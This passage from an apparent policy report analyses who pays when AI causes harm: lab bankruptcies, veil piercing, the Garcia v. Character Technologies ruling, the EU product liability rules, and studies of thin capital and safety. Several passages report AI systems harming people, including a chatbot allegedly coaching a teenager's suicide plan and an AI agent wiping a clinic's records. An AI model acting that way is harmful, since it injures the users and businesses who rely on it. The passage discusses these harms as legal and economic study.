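| Lab's assets | Supplier claims the court accepts | Each creditor recovers | Victims get | Suppliers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | $895.4 billion, all of Anthropic's commitments | 13.1% | $13.1 billion | $116.9 billion |
| $130 billion | $276.2 billion, the three clouds in full | 34.6% | $34.6 billion | $95.4 billion |
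| $130 billion | $55.2 billion, a fifth of what the clouds were promised | 83.7% | $83.7 billion | $46.3 billion |
| $249 billion | $276.2 billion, the three clouds in full | 66.2% | $66.2 billion | $182.8 billion |

The lab has $130 billion of assets, so it can pay its victims in full only if its suppliers claim $30 billion or less. The $895.4 billion row is close to a worst case, because a court would be unlikely to accept every commitment at face value.

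A court can also move a creditor behind the others, which is called equitable subordination, if that creditor treated them unfairly, for example by draining the lab of cash before it failed. Courts look harder at insiders. These include anyone who controls the lab and, in general, any firm with at least 20 percent of its voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so those holdings alone would not make them insiders. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025 and might be an insider if it still has more than 20 percent of the votes. Even an insider normally keeps its place in line unless it did something wrong. If the court subordinated all the cloud partners' claims, the victims in the example would get their full $100 billion.

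But a partner could also recover a much larger share of what it is owed than the victims would. A bankrupt company can choose which contracts to keep, but to keep one it must make up the payments it missed and go on paying in full. Because a lab can't operate without computers, it would probably keep its most useful cloud contracts. Those partners would then be paid in full under those contracts, while the victims waited for a share of what was left.

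### Paying victims in shares

If a bankrupt company is worth more as a running business than its assets would sell for, the court can approve a plan that keeps it open and gives the creditors some of its shares.

PG&E, a large Californian electricity and gas company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of wildfires. The worst, the Camp Fire of 2018, killed 85 people. PG&E thought the claims against it could exceed $30 billion. It kept supplying power throughout the bankruptcy. When it emerged in July 2020, it set up a trust for fire victims with a stated value of $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in shares, which gave the trust about 22 percent of the company.

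The shares gave the victims part of PG&E's future profits, whose value a sale of its power lines and trucks might not have captured. They also exposed the victims to the stock market. The shares were worth less than their stated value when PG&E emerged from bankruptcy, and the trust took years to sell them. Insurers that had already paid fire claims settled their own claims against PG&E for $11 billion in cash. By 2024 the trust was paying victims about 70 percent of their approved claims.

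A lab could pay its victims in the same way. Suppose a lab entered bankruptcy owing victims $100 billion, kept its cloud contracts and was worth $200 billion after accounting for the cost of those contracts. The victims could receive $100 billion in cash and shares, and the old shareholders, including the cloud partner, would keep the other half of the company's value. The compensation would come out of the lab's market value, and no shareholder would have to pay the lab's debts.

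This worked for PG&E partly because most of its customers had no other way to get electricity delivered. A business that uses Claude can switch to a rival's model within days, and the lab's researchers can also leave. A lab that had just caused a disaster might therefore be worth little more than its cash. If it kept its value, its victims would own part of the company that had hurt them, and until they sold their shares, their compensation would depend on sales of its next models.

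## When a victim can sue the cloud company

A victim who collects 35 cents on the dollar from a bankrupt lab has an obvious reason to sue the lab's cloud partner. American law offers two main ways to do so. The victim can ask a court to ignore the legal separation between the two companies, or can show that the partner itself did something wrong. Courts rarely ignore the separation, and a minority investor is about the hardest partner to reach this way. Claims about a partner's own conduct have a better chance, and one against Google has already survived an attempt to dismiss it.

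### Making shareholders pay the lab's debts

The rules on veil piercing differ between states, but most courts ask similar questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test. The shareholder must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no real existence of its own, and must have used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose. That misuse must also have caused the injury. Owning all the shares isn't enough, and neither is forming a company to limit liability, which the law allows.

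Underfunding a company usually isn't enough to make its owner liable either. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian run over by a taxi sued William Carlton, who had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay merely because the companies had so little, and said the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. The court was more open to enterprise liability, which treats separate companies that run one business as a single debtor. That would have let the victim collect from the other companies, but not from Carlton himself.

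In 1991 the law professor Robert Thompson published a study of about 1,600 American decisions on veil piercing. Courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company, which Anthropic now is.

Someone harmed by Anthropic's AI would probably fail the first part of the test, because Amazon and Google can't dominate a company in which they have almost no votes. Microsoft has had more influence over OpenAI, but even the British regulator that found "material influence" did not find actual control. An improper purpose would be just as hard to prove. Both labs have thousands of employees and large businesses of their own, so a court is unlikely to regard either as a sham.

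A parent company is easier to hold liable. SpaceX owns its AI business outright, so a victim could at least argue that SpaceX dominates it. The victim would still need evidence of abuse, such as SpaceX draining the subsidiary's cash when it knew lawsuits were coming.

### When a parent runs the plant

A company can't use limited liability to escape the consequences of its own actions. The leading case on this point is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1998.

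The opinion, available on FindLaw, concerns a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy the plant, which kept polluting the soil and groundwater. CPC sold the business in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. State officials then found thousands of leaking drums, some of them exploding. The federal government sued CPC and others for the cost of the clean-up, well into the tens of millions of dollars.

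Federal law makes anyone who "operated" a polluting facility pay for cleaning it up. The trial judge held CPC liable largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and put its own officials in senior jobs at the subsidiary. The Supreme Court thought the judge had confused running the subsidiary with running the plant. A parent that controls its subsidiary owes the subsidiary's debts only if a court pierces the corporate veil, but if the parent manages the plant's pollution, it is liable for what it did, even if it has kept the two companies properly separate.

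The Court said that a parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable, because this is the normal work of an investor. If somebody works for both companies, courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its business. But G.R.D. Williams, a CPC official with no job at the subsidiary, had issued directives about how it should answer environmental regulators. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Williams's actions went beyond the normal work of an investor.

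No comparable federal statute makes whoever "operates" an AI model pay for the harm it causes. But the principle is much older than the pollution law, and a court could apply it to a cloud partner. An Amazon executive who asked Anthropic for its accounts or its general safety policy would be acting as a normal investor. But if a Microsoft employee with no job at OpenAI told OpenAI's staff to skip a test before releasing a model, that would look much more like what Williams did.

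This gives a cautious partner a reason to stay out of a lab's safety decisions, even where its help would make the model safer. (Economists have since used the *Bestfoods* ruling to study whether parents' liability affects pollution.)

### Careless partners and resellers

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the cloud company owed them a duty of care. American courts don't usually require one company to protect strangers from another company's products. But a company that takes on safety work for someone else and does it carelessly can be liable if its carelessness increased the danger, if it took over a duty that the other company owed to strangers, or if someone was harmed by relying on its work.

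Microsoft's part in the joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's models before release, might fit this exception, but renting out computers would not. Lior similarly told Axios that the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

A partner that is liable for its own conduct can't simply blame the software. According to *Acting with AI*, a California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The law may not apply to a cloud company that only rents out machines, because it may not have done any of those things.

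In most states, resale exposes the partner to strict product liability as a seller. The victim doesn't have to be the buyer. Florida, for example, protects bystanders whom a seller could have expected to be at risk. Florida also applies strict liability to companies that lease out defective products, but that wouldn't help a victim much if the rented chips worked properly.

Courts have disagreed over whether running a marketplace makes Amazon a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its website and that allegedly exploded. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a case about a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed. It held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the product.

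Amazon does more for an AI model than for most products on its website. It bills the customer and takes a fee, and it also runs the model on its own machines. But Anthropic also signs contracts with those customers, so Amazon could argue that Anthropic is the real seller. Courts haven't settled how the battery cases apply to AI models.

Many states also protect "innocent sellers", which neither made a product nor changed it. This protection often ends if the maker is insolvent or the victim can't sue the maker in that state. A reseller could be protected while the lab is solvent but become liable when the lab goes bankrupt. This exception may be especially useful to victims because it applies when the lab can't pay.

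Product liability might not help a clinic whose records an AI agent wiped. It mainly covers injuries and damage to property, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property. A patient who missed urgent treatment because of the lost records would have a stronger claim.

When a cloud company deploys its own model, the victim doesn't need these arguments about partners. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's suit over Google's Gemini on school laptops. They allege that Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter in a suicide plan. Because Google made Gemini, it can't say that another company did, though it can still dispute what Gemini did.

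### Google and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he grew attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

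According to Garcia's complaint, Google's connection with the app began before the company that launched it existed. Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for conversation, and in 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched its app about a year later. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with computing in exchange for a convertible note.

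On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced that Google would take a non-exclusive licence to its model in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Google rehired both founders and gave up its note. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that dozens of other employees left for Google. So Google obtained the start-up's technology and many of its people without buying the company. TechSpot reported in *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* that Google told the court it had no ownership stake in the start-up.

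In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including claims against Google. She was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid case, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

Garcia mainly argued that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm.

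Garcia alleged that the model was defective because it behaved too much like a person. Judge Conway said it would not be enough for the claim against Google if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway decided that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

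Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google replied that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed any part of the app. Bergman's reading seems too broad, because chips don't make a chatbot act like a person, and Judge Conway relied on Google's alleged contribution to the model as well as its computers. A cloud partner that supplied only chips would have a much better defence.

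Conway also held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims were about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not about the ideas in its conversations. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment, but she was not ready to accept that so early in the case.

Her reasoning on negligence is less convincing. She found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. This plainly describes Character Technologies, but she did not explain how Google controlled an app that another company ran.

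Garcia also tried a form of veil piercing, against the founders rather than Google. She alleged that they had set up the start-up to get around Google's safety rules and then left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. She needed this argument to bring them before a Florida court. Conway let her look for evidence but did not rule on the argument.

The case never went to trial. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, but didn't disclose the terms. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed this one. The ruling still helps plaintiffs, because a cloud company that can't get a case dismissed early has to hand over documents and has more reason to settle.

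Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The bid was for a licence to the company's technology (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), so other assets might bring in more money. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) said that it wanted to sell its assets free of existing claims and that the court hearing would be on December 3 and 4. In such a sale, victims can usually claim a share of the proceeds but can't sue the buyer over the old company's debts.

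The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes it to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". As of August, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Even so, this is the closest real example of what critics of the partnerships fear. Much of Google's $2.7 billion reportedly went to buy out the start-up's investors. A family that could sue only Character Technologies would have to compete with the company's other creditors for what is left, while a family with a good claim against Google could collect in full.

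### Helping somebody else do wrong

A company that helps another commit a wrong can be liable for the consequences. *Acting with AI* cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, people can be liable if they act on a common plan, substantially help someone else breach a duty, or breach a duty of their own while helping to bring about the harm.

The help can be fairly ordinary. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar killed a doctor who found him in the house. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and had not planned any killing, but she had kept the accounts for his stolen goods for years. A federal appeals court held her liable for the death. It considered what she helped with, how much she helped and for how long, whether she was present, her relationship with the burglar and her state of mind.

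*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) made such claims against technology companies harder to win. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the platforms had treated the group much like any other user and the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

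A cloud company that rents computers to anyone with a credit card seems to be in much the same position as Twitter. But Conway thought Google's help for Character Technologies was different, because Google offered such services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to the start-up's needs. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic on a far larger scale, under negotiated contracts, so they might also struggle to argue that their services are routine.

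They would have a better defence on knowledge. Under the rule Conway applied, the helper must actually know about the wrong, not just have reason to know. She thought Garcia's allegations could meet this test because Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of models like LaMDA. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not at that stage consider evidence that Google or Character Technologies had later fixed those problems. If they had, or if Google believed they had, the claim might have failed before trial.

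A cloud company can also know that a model is dangerous without knowing that the lab is acting wrongfully by releasing it. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised concerns about an Anthropic model. A victim's lawyer would want to see exactly what they were, but they might have been too general to prove that Amazon knew of any wrongdoing. Here too, a partner may feel safer asking fewer questions.

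Copyright plaintiffs now have to prove more. The music industry won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers repeatedly reported for downloading songs illegally. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

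The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright. The decision should give even stronger protection to a cloud company that only rents chips to a lab. It does not directly change the rules for injuries and deaths, although defendants will surely cite it in those cases.

*Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, a separate copyright rule for companies that profit directly from infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court had cleared Cox under that rule because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Microsoft takes a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, so it could not rely on quite the same argument. But a copyright owner would still have to show that the infringement itself brought in money and that Microsoft could have stopped it.

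### The suits against Microsoft

The Adams estate's wrongful death suit, filed in December 2025 over the Connecticut murder-suicide, is the most direct test of a cloud partner's responsibility for safety. It names OpenAI, its cloud partner Microsoft, Sam Altman, and 20 unidentified OpenAI employees and investors as defendants.

The estate alleges that Microsoft approved a release while knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short. If that is true, Microsoft went beyond the ordinary supervision that *Bestfoods* allows an investor. The estate would still have to connect the approval to the killing. Evidence that Microsoft could have stopped or delayed the release would help, as would evidence that proper testing would have revealed ChatGPT's alleged tendency to feed delusions. Microsoft could answer that its approval was a formality or that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. The suit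 was still pending in April 2026.

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to train AI models. The Times says Microsoft built the computing system for training the models and used them in its own search engine and assistants. In April 2025 the judge dismissed some lesser claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that both companies contributed to infringement by users.

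*Cox* has since weakened the claim about users, but not the claim that Microsoft itself copied articles. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports on newly unsealed records in which a Microsoft director called training on news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". One employee's opinion doesn't settle what the law allows, but it could help a plaintiff who makes the copying claim argue that any infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum damages. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in copyright litigation, arguing that training on copyrighted writing is legal. If courts agree, Microsoft can't be liable for helping with the training either.

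### Europe's new rules

In Europe, a victim's best claim may depend more on the cloud partner's place in the supply chain than on what it knew. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness.

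The directive also helps victims prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose documents, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, as long as the victim's case is at least likely.

The maker of the product is liable first. A company also counts as the maker if it sells the product under its own name, so Microsoft would be liable for a defect in Copilot even if the fault came from an OpenAI model inside it. A company that substantially modifies another company's product, outside the original maker's control, counts as the maker of the modified version. This rule could apply to a cloud partner that retrained a lab's model and made it dangerous.

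The maker of a defective component is liable too, and components include digital services that a product needs to work. Suppose a cloud partner runs the filter that stops a lab's model from giving dangerous instructions, and a fault in the partner's service switches the filter off. The partner could be liable as the maker of a component. If the partner instead supplied computers that worked properly, and the lab had trained the model badly, the partner's component would not be defective.

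When the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer, the company that first puts the product on the European market. The leading American labs sell to Europeans through both their own subsidiaries and the clouds. Amazon's European business could be liable as the importer if it were the first to supply a model there. If the lab's Irish subsidiary were first, it would be the importer, and it might have little money to pay damages.

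Other sellers face less risk. A distributor is liable only if the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule covers an online marketplace that leads consumers to think it supplies the product itself. A cloud partner in either position can usually avoid liability by answering in time. Unlike the American innocent-seller laws, the directive doesn't make the distributor pay just because the company it names is bankrupt.

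Where several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Contracts between the companies can't take that right away, although an indemnity can determine who ends up paying. A lab's bankruptcy would therefore matter much less to a victim if a solvent cloud partner were also the importer.

The directive has some large gaps. Only people, not companies, can claim, so the clinic could not recover anything for its wiped records, but one of its patients could claim for an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. People can also claim for the destruction of their personal data, but not for the destruction of data they use for work.

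Bad advice may also fall outside the directive, which does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled under the previous directive on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI company might make the same argument about a chatbot's answers. A victim could reply, much as Garcia did, that the fault was in the software's design.

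A separate law, the Digital Services Act, protects companies that passively store other people's material. A hosting company is not liable for illegal content its customers store if the company doesn't know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. It also has no general duty to monitor what customers store. The protection covers cloud computing, but only if the company stays neutral.

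This protection suits a cloud company that stores a lab's files better than one that sells the lab's model. A company that is liable under the Product Liability Directive as a maker or importer remains liable even if it is also a host. It is less clear how the Digital Services Act applies to a program that causes harm while running on the host's machines, since the act mainly deals with illegal content.

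A cloud company that partners with an AI lab takes on the legal risks of every role it plays. Amazon's legal risk from Anthropic therefore probably comes more from reselling Claude than from owning shares, even though the shares are worth far more to Amazon.

| Partner's role | A victim's best claim in the US | Likely exposure in the US | Likely exposure in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure host | Aiding a wrong, if the host knew about it and gave substantial help | Low | Low, unless its own service was defective |
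| Investor without control | Veil piercing | Very low | None from owning shares alone |
| Reseller | Product liability as a seller | Moderate, and often higher if the lab is insolvent | High as an importer or under its own brand; low as a distributor that names its supplier |
| Co-developer | Negligence, or liability for a defective component | High if its work contributed to the fault | High if it made the product or a defective component |

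## How thin capital affected safety in other industries

The case against the partnerships assumes that companies with less to lose take less care. Economists have tested this on chemical plants, oil wells and fuel tanks by looking at how companies behaved after a law or court ruling changed how much they or their backers might have to pay for damage. The results supported the assumption in all three. How far they apply to AI is less clear, because most of the harms were routine, such as leaking waste, and many of the companies were tiny.

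### Chemical plants and their parents

The 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Before the ruling, courts in some regions made a parent pay for cleaning up a toxic site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or could have. Courts in the other regions already held parents liable only if the corporate veil could be pierced. The ruling created a natural experiment because it gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

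Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that the new protection raised subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. They used federal records from 1994 to 2003 on the plants of 6,953 parent companies, and looked mainly at chemicals released into the ground, which the clean-up law targets. Some parents owned plants in both groups of regions, so they could compare plants with the same owner in the same year. A parent's bad year can't explain the difference, because it would have affected all its plants.

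The plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. Their output and employment hardly changed, but they became 15 to 17 percent less likely to improve their production processes in ways that cut waste, for example by modifying equipment. They kept up other measures, such as better record-keeping.

The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, a sign of weak finances. This fits the theory, since a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay for the clean-up. The effect was nearly three times as strong for plants with publicly traded parents. Among those parents, it was concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Akey and Appel warn, however, that these groups of companies also differed in other ways.

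Several checks support the result. Plants without a parent company did not pollute more after the ruling, and neither air nor water pollution clearly rose. The main weakness is in the measurement, because nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms, a common fix that can distort the size of an effect. They report that adding 1,000 pounds instead made little difference, and that emissions also rose at plants that were already polluting the ground.

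A rise of 5 to 9 percent is small compared with the hypothetical lab example, where a lab with a fifth of the necessary assets was five times as likely to cause a disaster. But the ruling removed only part of the threat to parent companies, which could still lose their investment in the subsidiary and whose working plants were still regulated on how they handled waste. The study is good evidence that protecting a parent company from liability reduces care, but it doesn't measure the full difference in care between a rich company and a poor one.

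### Oil wells in Texas

Texas made a much bigger change in June 2001, when it passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond, a guarantee that somebody else will pay for a clean-up if the producer doesn't. The rule took effect over the year from March 2002, as each company renewed its licence. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety record, so a poor or careless driller had to pay more to stay in business.

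Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, reports that a fifth of the producers took in less than about $27,000 a year, and that many of these companies then left the industry. The figures, which are in an online appendix, cover companies that were already producing before 1997 and use years that run from March to February.

| Size of company | Left the industry in 2001 | Left the industry in 2002 |
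|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All companies | 9.2% | 14.9% |

More companies left after the rule took effect, but they abandoned about 3 unsealed wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules also fell by about a quarter across the industry and about a third among the smallest 80 percent of companies, while large drillers showed no meaningful change.

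Blowouts, which are uncontrolled eruptions of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. They are the closest thing in these studies to a sudden disaster. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals, so it is unclear whether small drillers accounted for the improvement.

Part of the improvement came from a change in which companies drilled. The regulator had assigned each company its renewal month, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had bonds with companies that didn't yet need them. Once bonded, the smallest 80 percent of companies cut their output by about 5 percent. They also gave up leases, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Letting companies operate with thin capital had apparently caused harm partly by keeping careless ones in business.

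The main weakness of Boomhower's study is that the rule reached every producer in Texas within a year, so the pollution results depend mostly on comparing the state before and after. Something else might have changed at the same time. Texas's other new rules for drillers in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they probably don't explain the results. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller but still large, at 51 percent. However, the Louisiana data were less detailed and covered far fewer companies.

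The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in the state had no established owner, and that at least eight had burst with brine since October 2024.

One reason may be that large companies pass old wells on. Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman studied California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania and found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). These transfers are associated with greater environmental risk, though they may also save money. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so the bill can easily exceed what a small owner has. The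 pattern fits Ringleb and Wiggins's 1990 argument that the risk of very large liabilities encourages companies to split off hazardous work.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Many American states set up public funds to pay for clean-ups, and generally charged owners of old, risky tanks little more than other owners. Michigan gave up its fund in the 1990s and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared Michigan with nearby states that kept their funds, and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than a fifth.

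Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that results when a company expects the government to pay for the harm it causes. The Michigan study suggests that this can be serious, but it covers a change in only one state. It also tests something slightly different from the other studies, because tank owners had somebody to pay for their leaks both before and after the switch. The switch mainly changed whether carelessness cost them money.

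### When the bank might have to pay

A cloud partner resembles a bank more than a parent company, because it supplies a lab with money and equipment but doesn't run the lab. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from a law that Congress passed in 1996 to protect lenders. Before then, a federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia had said that a lender could owe cleanup costs for a borrower's property merely because it could influence how the borrower handled waste. Lenders elsewhere faced less risk, so the law made the most difference in those three states.

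Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compared 250 plants in the three states with about 3,150 plants in the rest of the country from 1992 to 1999. The average plant employed 591 people, so these were not tiny businesses. After the law protected their lenders, plants in the three states released about 13 percent more of the pollution covered by the clean-up law. Their output did not change, and neither did their air pollution, which the clean-up law doesn't cover.

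The increase was larger at companies that had borrowed heavily or were close to bankruptcy, and for chemicals that cause cancer. A bank worried about clean-up costs would probably have watched these borrowers and chemicals most closely. Bellon concludes that banks had been pressing borrowers to take care and then eased off. But Bellon lacked good data on the companies' loans, and so in the 2021 draft infers the banks' behaviour from the pollution.

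The study's main weakness is that all the plants that lost this scrutiny were in the Southeast, so another change there around 1996 could have produced the same pattern. Bellon checked a dozen measures of the states' taxes, finances and economies and found nothing unusual, but this can't rule out every other cause. Some of the numbers also depend on the method. The draft found that plants became about 37 percent less likely to make their production processes cleaner, whereas the 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* puts the fall in investment in pollution control at 14.7 percent. The draft's finding that plants broke more waste rules reverses if the analysis leaves out trends over time.

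The 2026 version also adds some evidence that banks at greater risk of liability offered worse loan terms, which gave borrowers a financial reason to clean up. These banks may also have monitored borrowers by lending for shorter periods.

Higher interest rates alone may not be enough, however. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, studied banks that became subject to stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a crisis. These banks began charging polluters more, by about as much as if the borrower's credit rating had dropped one or two notches, but emissions did not fall. Perhaps the banks were only protecting themselves against losses on the loans. A bank that might have to pay for the clean-up has a much stronger reason to insist on changes at the plant.

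### Which AI companies the findings fit

The Texas results apply most directly to small companies that build products on another company's model, such as the dental wholesaler whose agent wiped a clinic's records. Like the small drillers, these companies can cause more harm than they can pay for, and the harm is common enough for insurers to price. The richest labs look more like the large drillers, at least for harms in the low billions. Anthropic had about $249 billion after its public offering, so a rule that guaranteed payment of a $1 billion claim would probably barely change its behaviour.

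Even Anthropic, like a small driller, could pay for only a small part of the damage from the largest disasters. A driller with $27,000 in annual revenue could use it to cover 15 percent of the $180,000 cost of sealing a well. Anthropic's money would cover less than 2 percent of a $16 trillion disaster. The comparison is crude because revenue isn't the same as assets.

An important difference is that drillers know they will eventually have to pay to seal every well, while a lab's managers would be responding to a small chance of something that has never happened, which overconfident managers may ignore. The fall in blowouts is some evidence that companies also prevent sudden accidents when they can't escape the cost. But Texas drillers had seen blowouts before, and insurers could look up how often they happened.

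A company that can pay for the harm it causes may still be careless. Akey and Appel cite a 2017 study by Shapira and Zingales of the chemical company DuPont, which polluted even though its managers understood that it might be liable. Even a rich company can decide that the risk is worth taking if victims may not sue for decades or may never find out what harmed them. An AI lab might reason the same way about harms that are hard to trace to its model.

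Akey and Appel's results bear on companies that own AI labs outright, as SpaceX does. They counted a company as a parent only if it held at least half of the voting shares in the business that ran the plant, and no cloud partner holds close to that share of Anthropic's votes. Still, their study gives reason to doubt that big, well-known corporations will maintain safety spending just to protect their reputations. Pollution increased most at plants with publicly traded parents, which had the most reputation to lose.

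The evidence on lenders applies better to Anthropic's partners, Amazon and Google. Banks had no votes in the companies they lent to, yet they seem to have made those companies more careful when the banks themselves might have had to pay for the damage. This weakens the argument that Amazon and Google can do nothing about safety at Anthropic because they lack votes. They too could attach conditions to their money or to reselling a model.

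But making a cloud partner liable might do less for safety than making a bank liable did. A bank is more cautious because it gains nothing extra when a borrower's gamble pays off, whereas Amazon's shares in Anthropic could double in value. Banks also knew what to ask for, because they could send an inspector to look for leaking drums, but there is much less agreement about which tests of an AI model matter. And if a borrower refused its conditions, a bank could usually lend to another factory, while a cloud partner would find few other labs that can use computers on the scale that Anthropic does.

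In both pollution studies, companies took less care only with the kind of harm that the legal change covered, so ground pollution rose but air pollution did not. If AI companies respond the same way, the threat of copyright suits will make them careful about copyright but give them little reason to stop their agents from breaking into computers. A lab's overall record in court would then be a poor guide to how it handles the risk of a catastrophe.

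### What comparable AI data would look like

Disasters would be too rare for a count of them to show whether labs were taking enough care. Suppose ten labs each had a 0.25 percent chance of causing a disaster every year. Together they would cause one about every 40 years on average. If they all took the efficient amount of care and each cut the chance to 0.05 percent, they would cause one about every 200 years. Researchers would need centuries of records to tell these two rates apart with any confidence.

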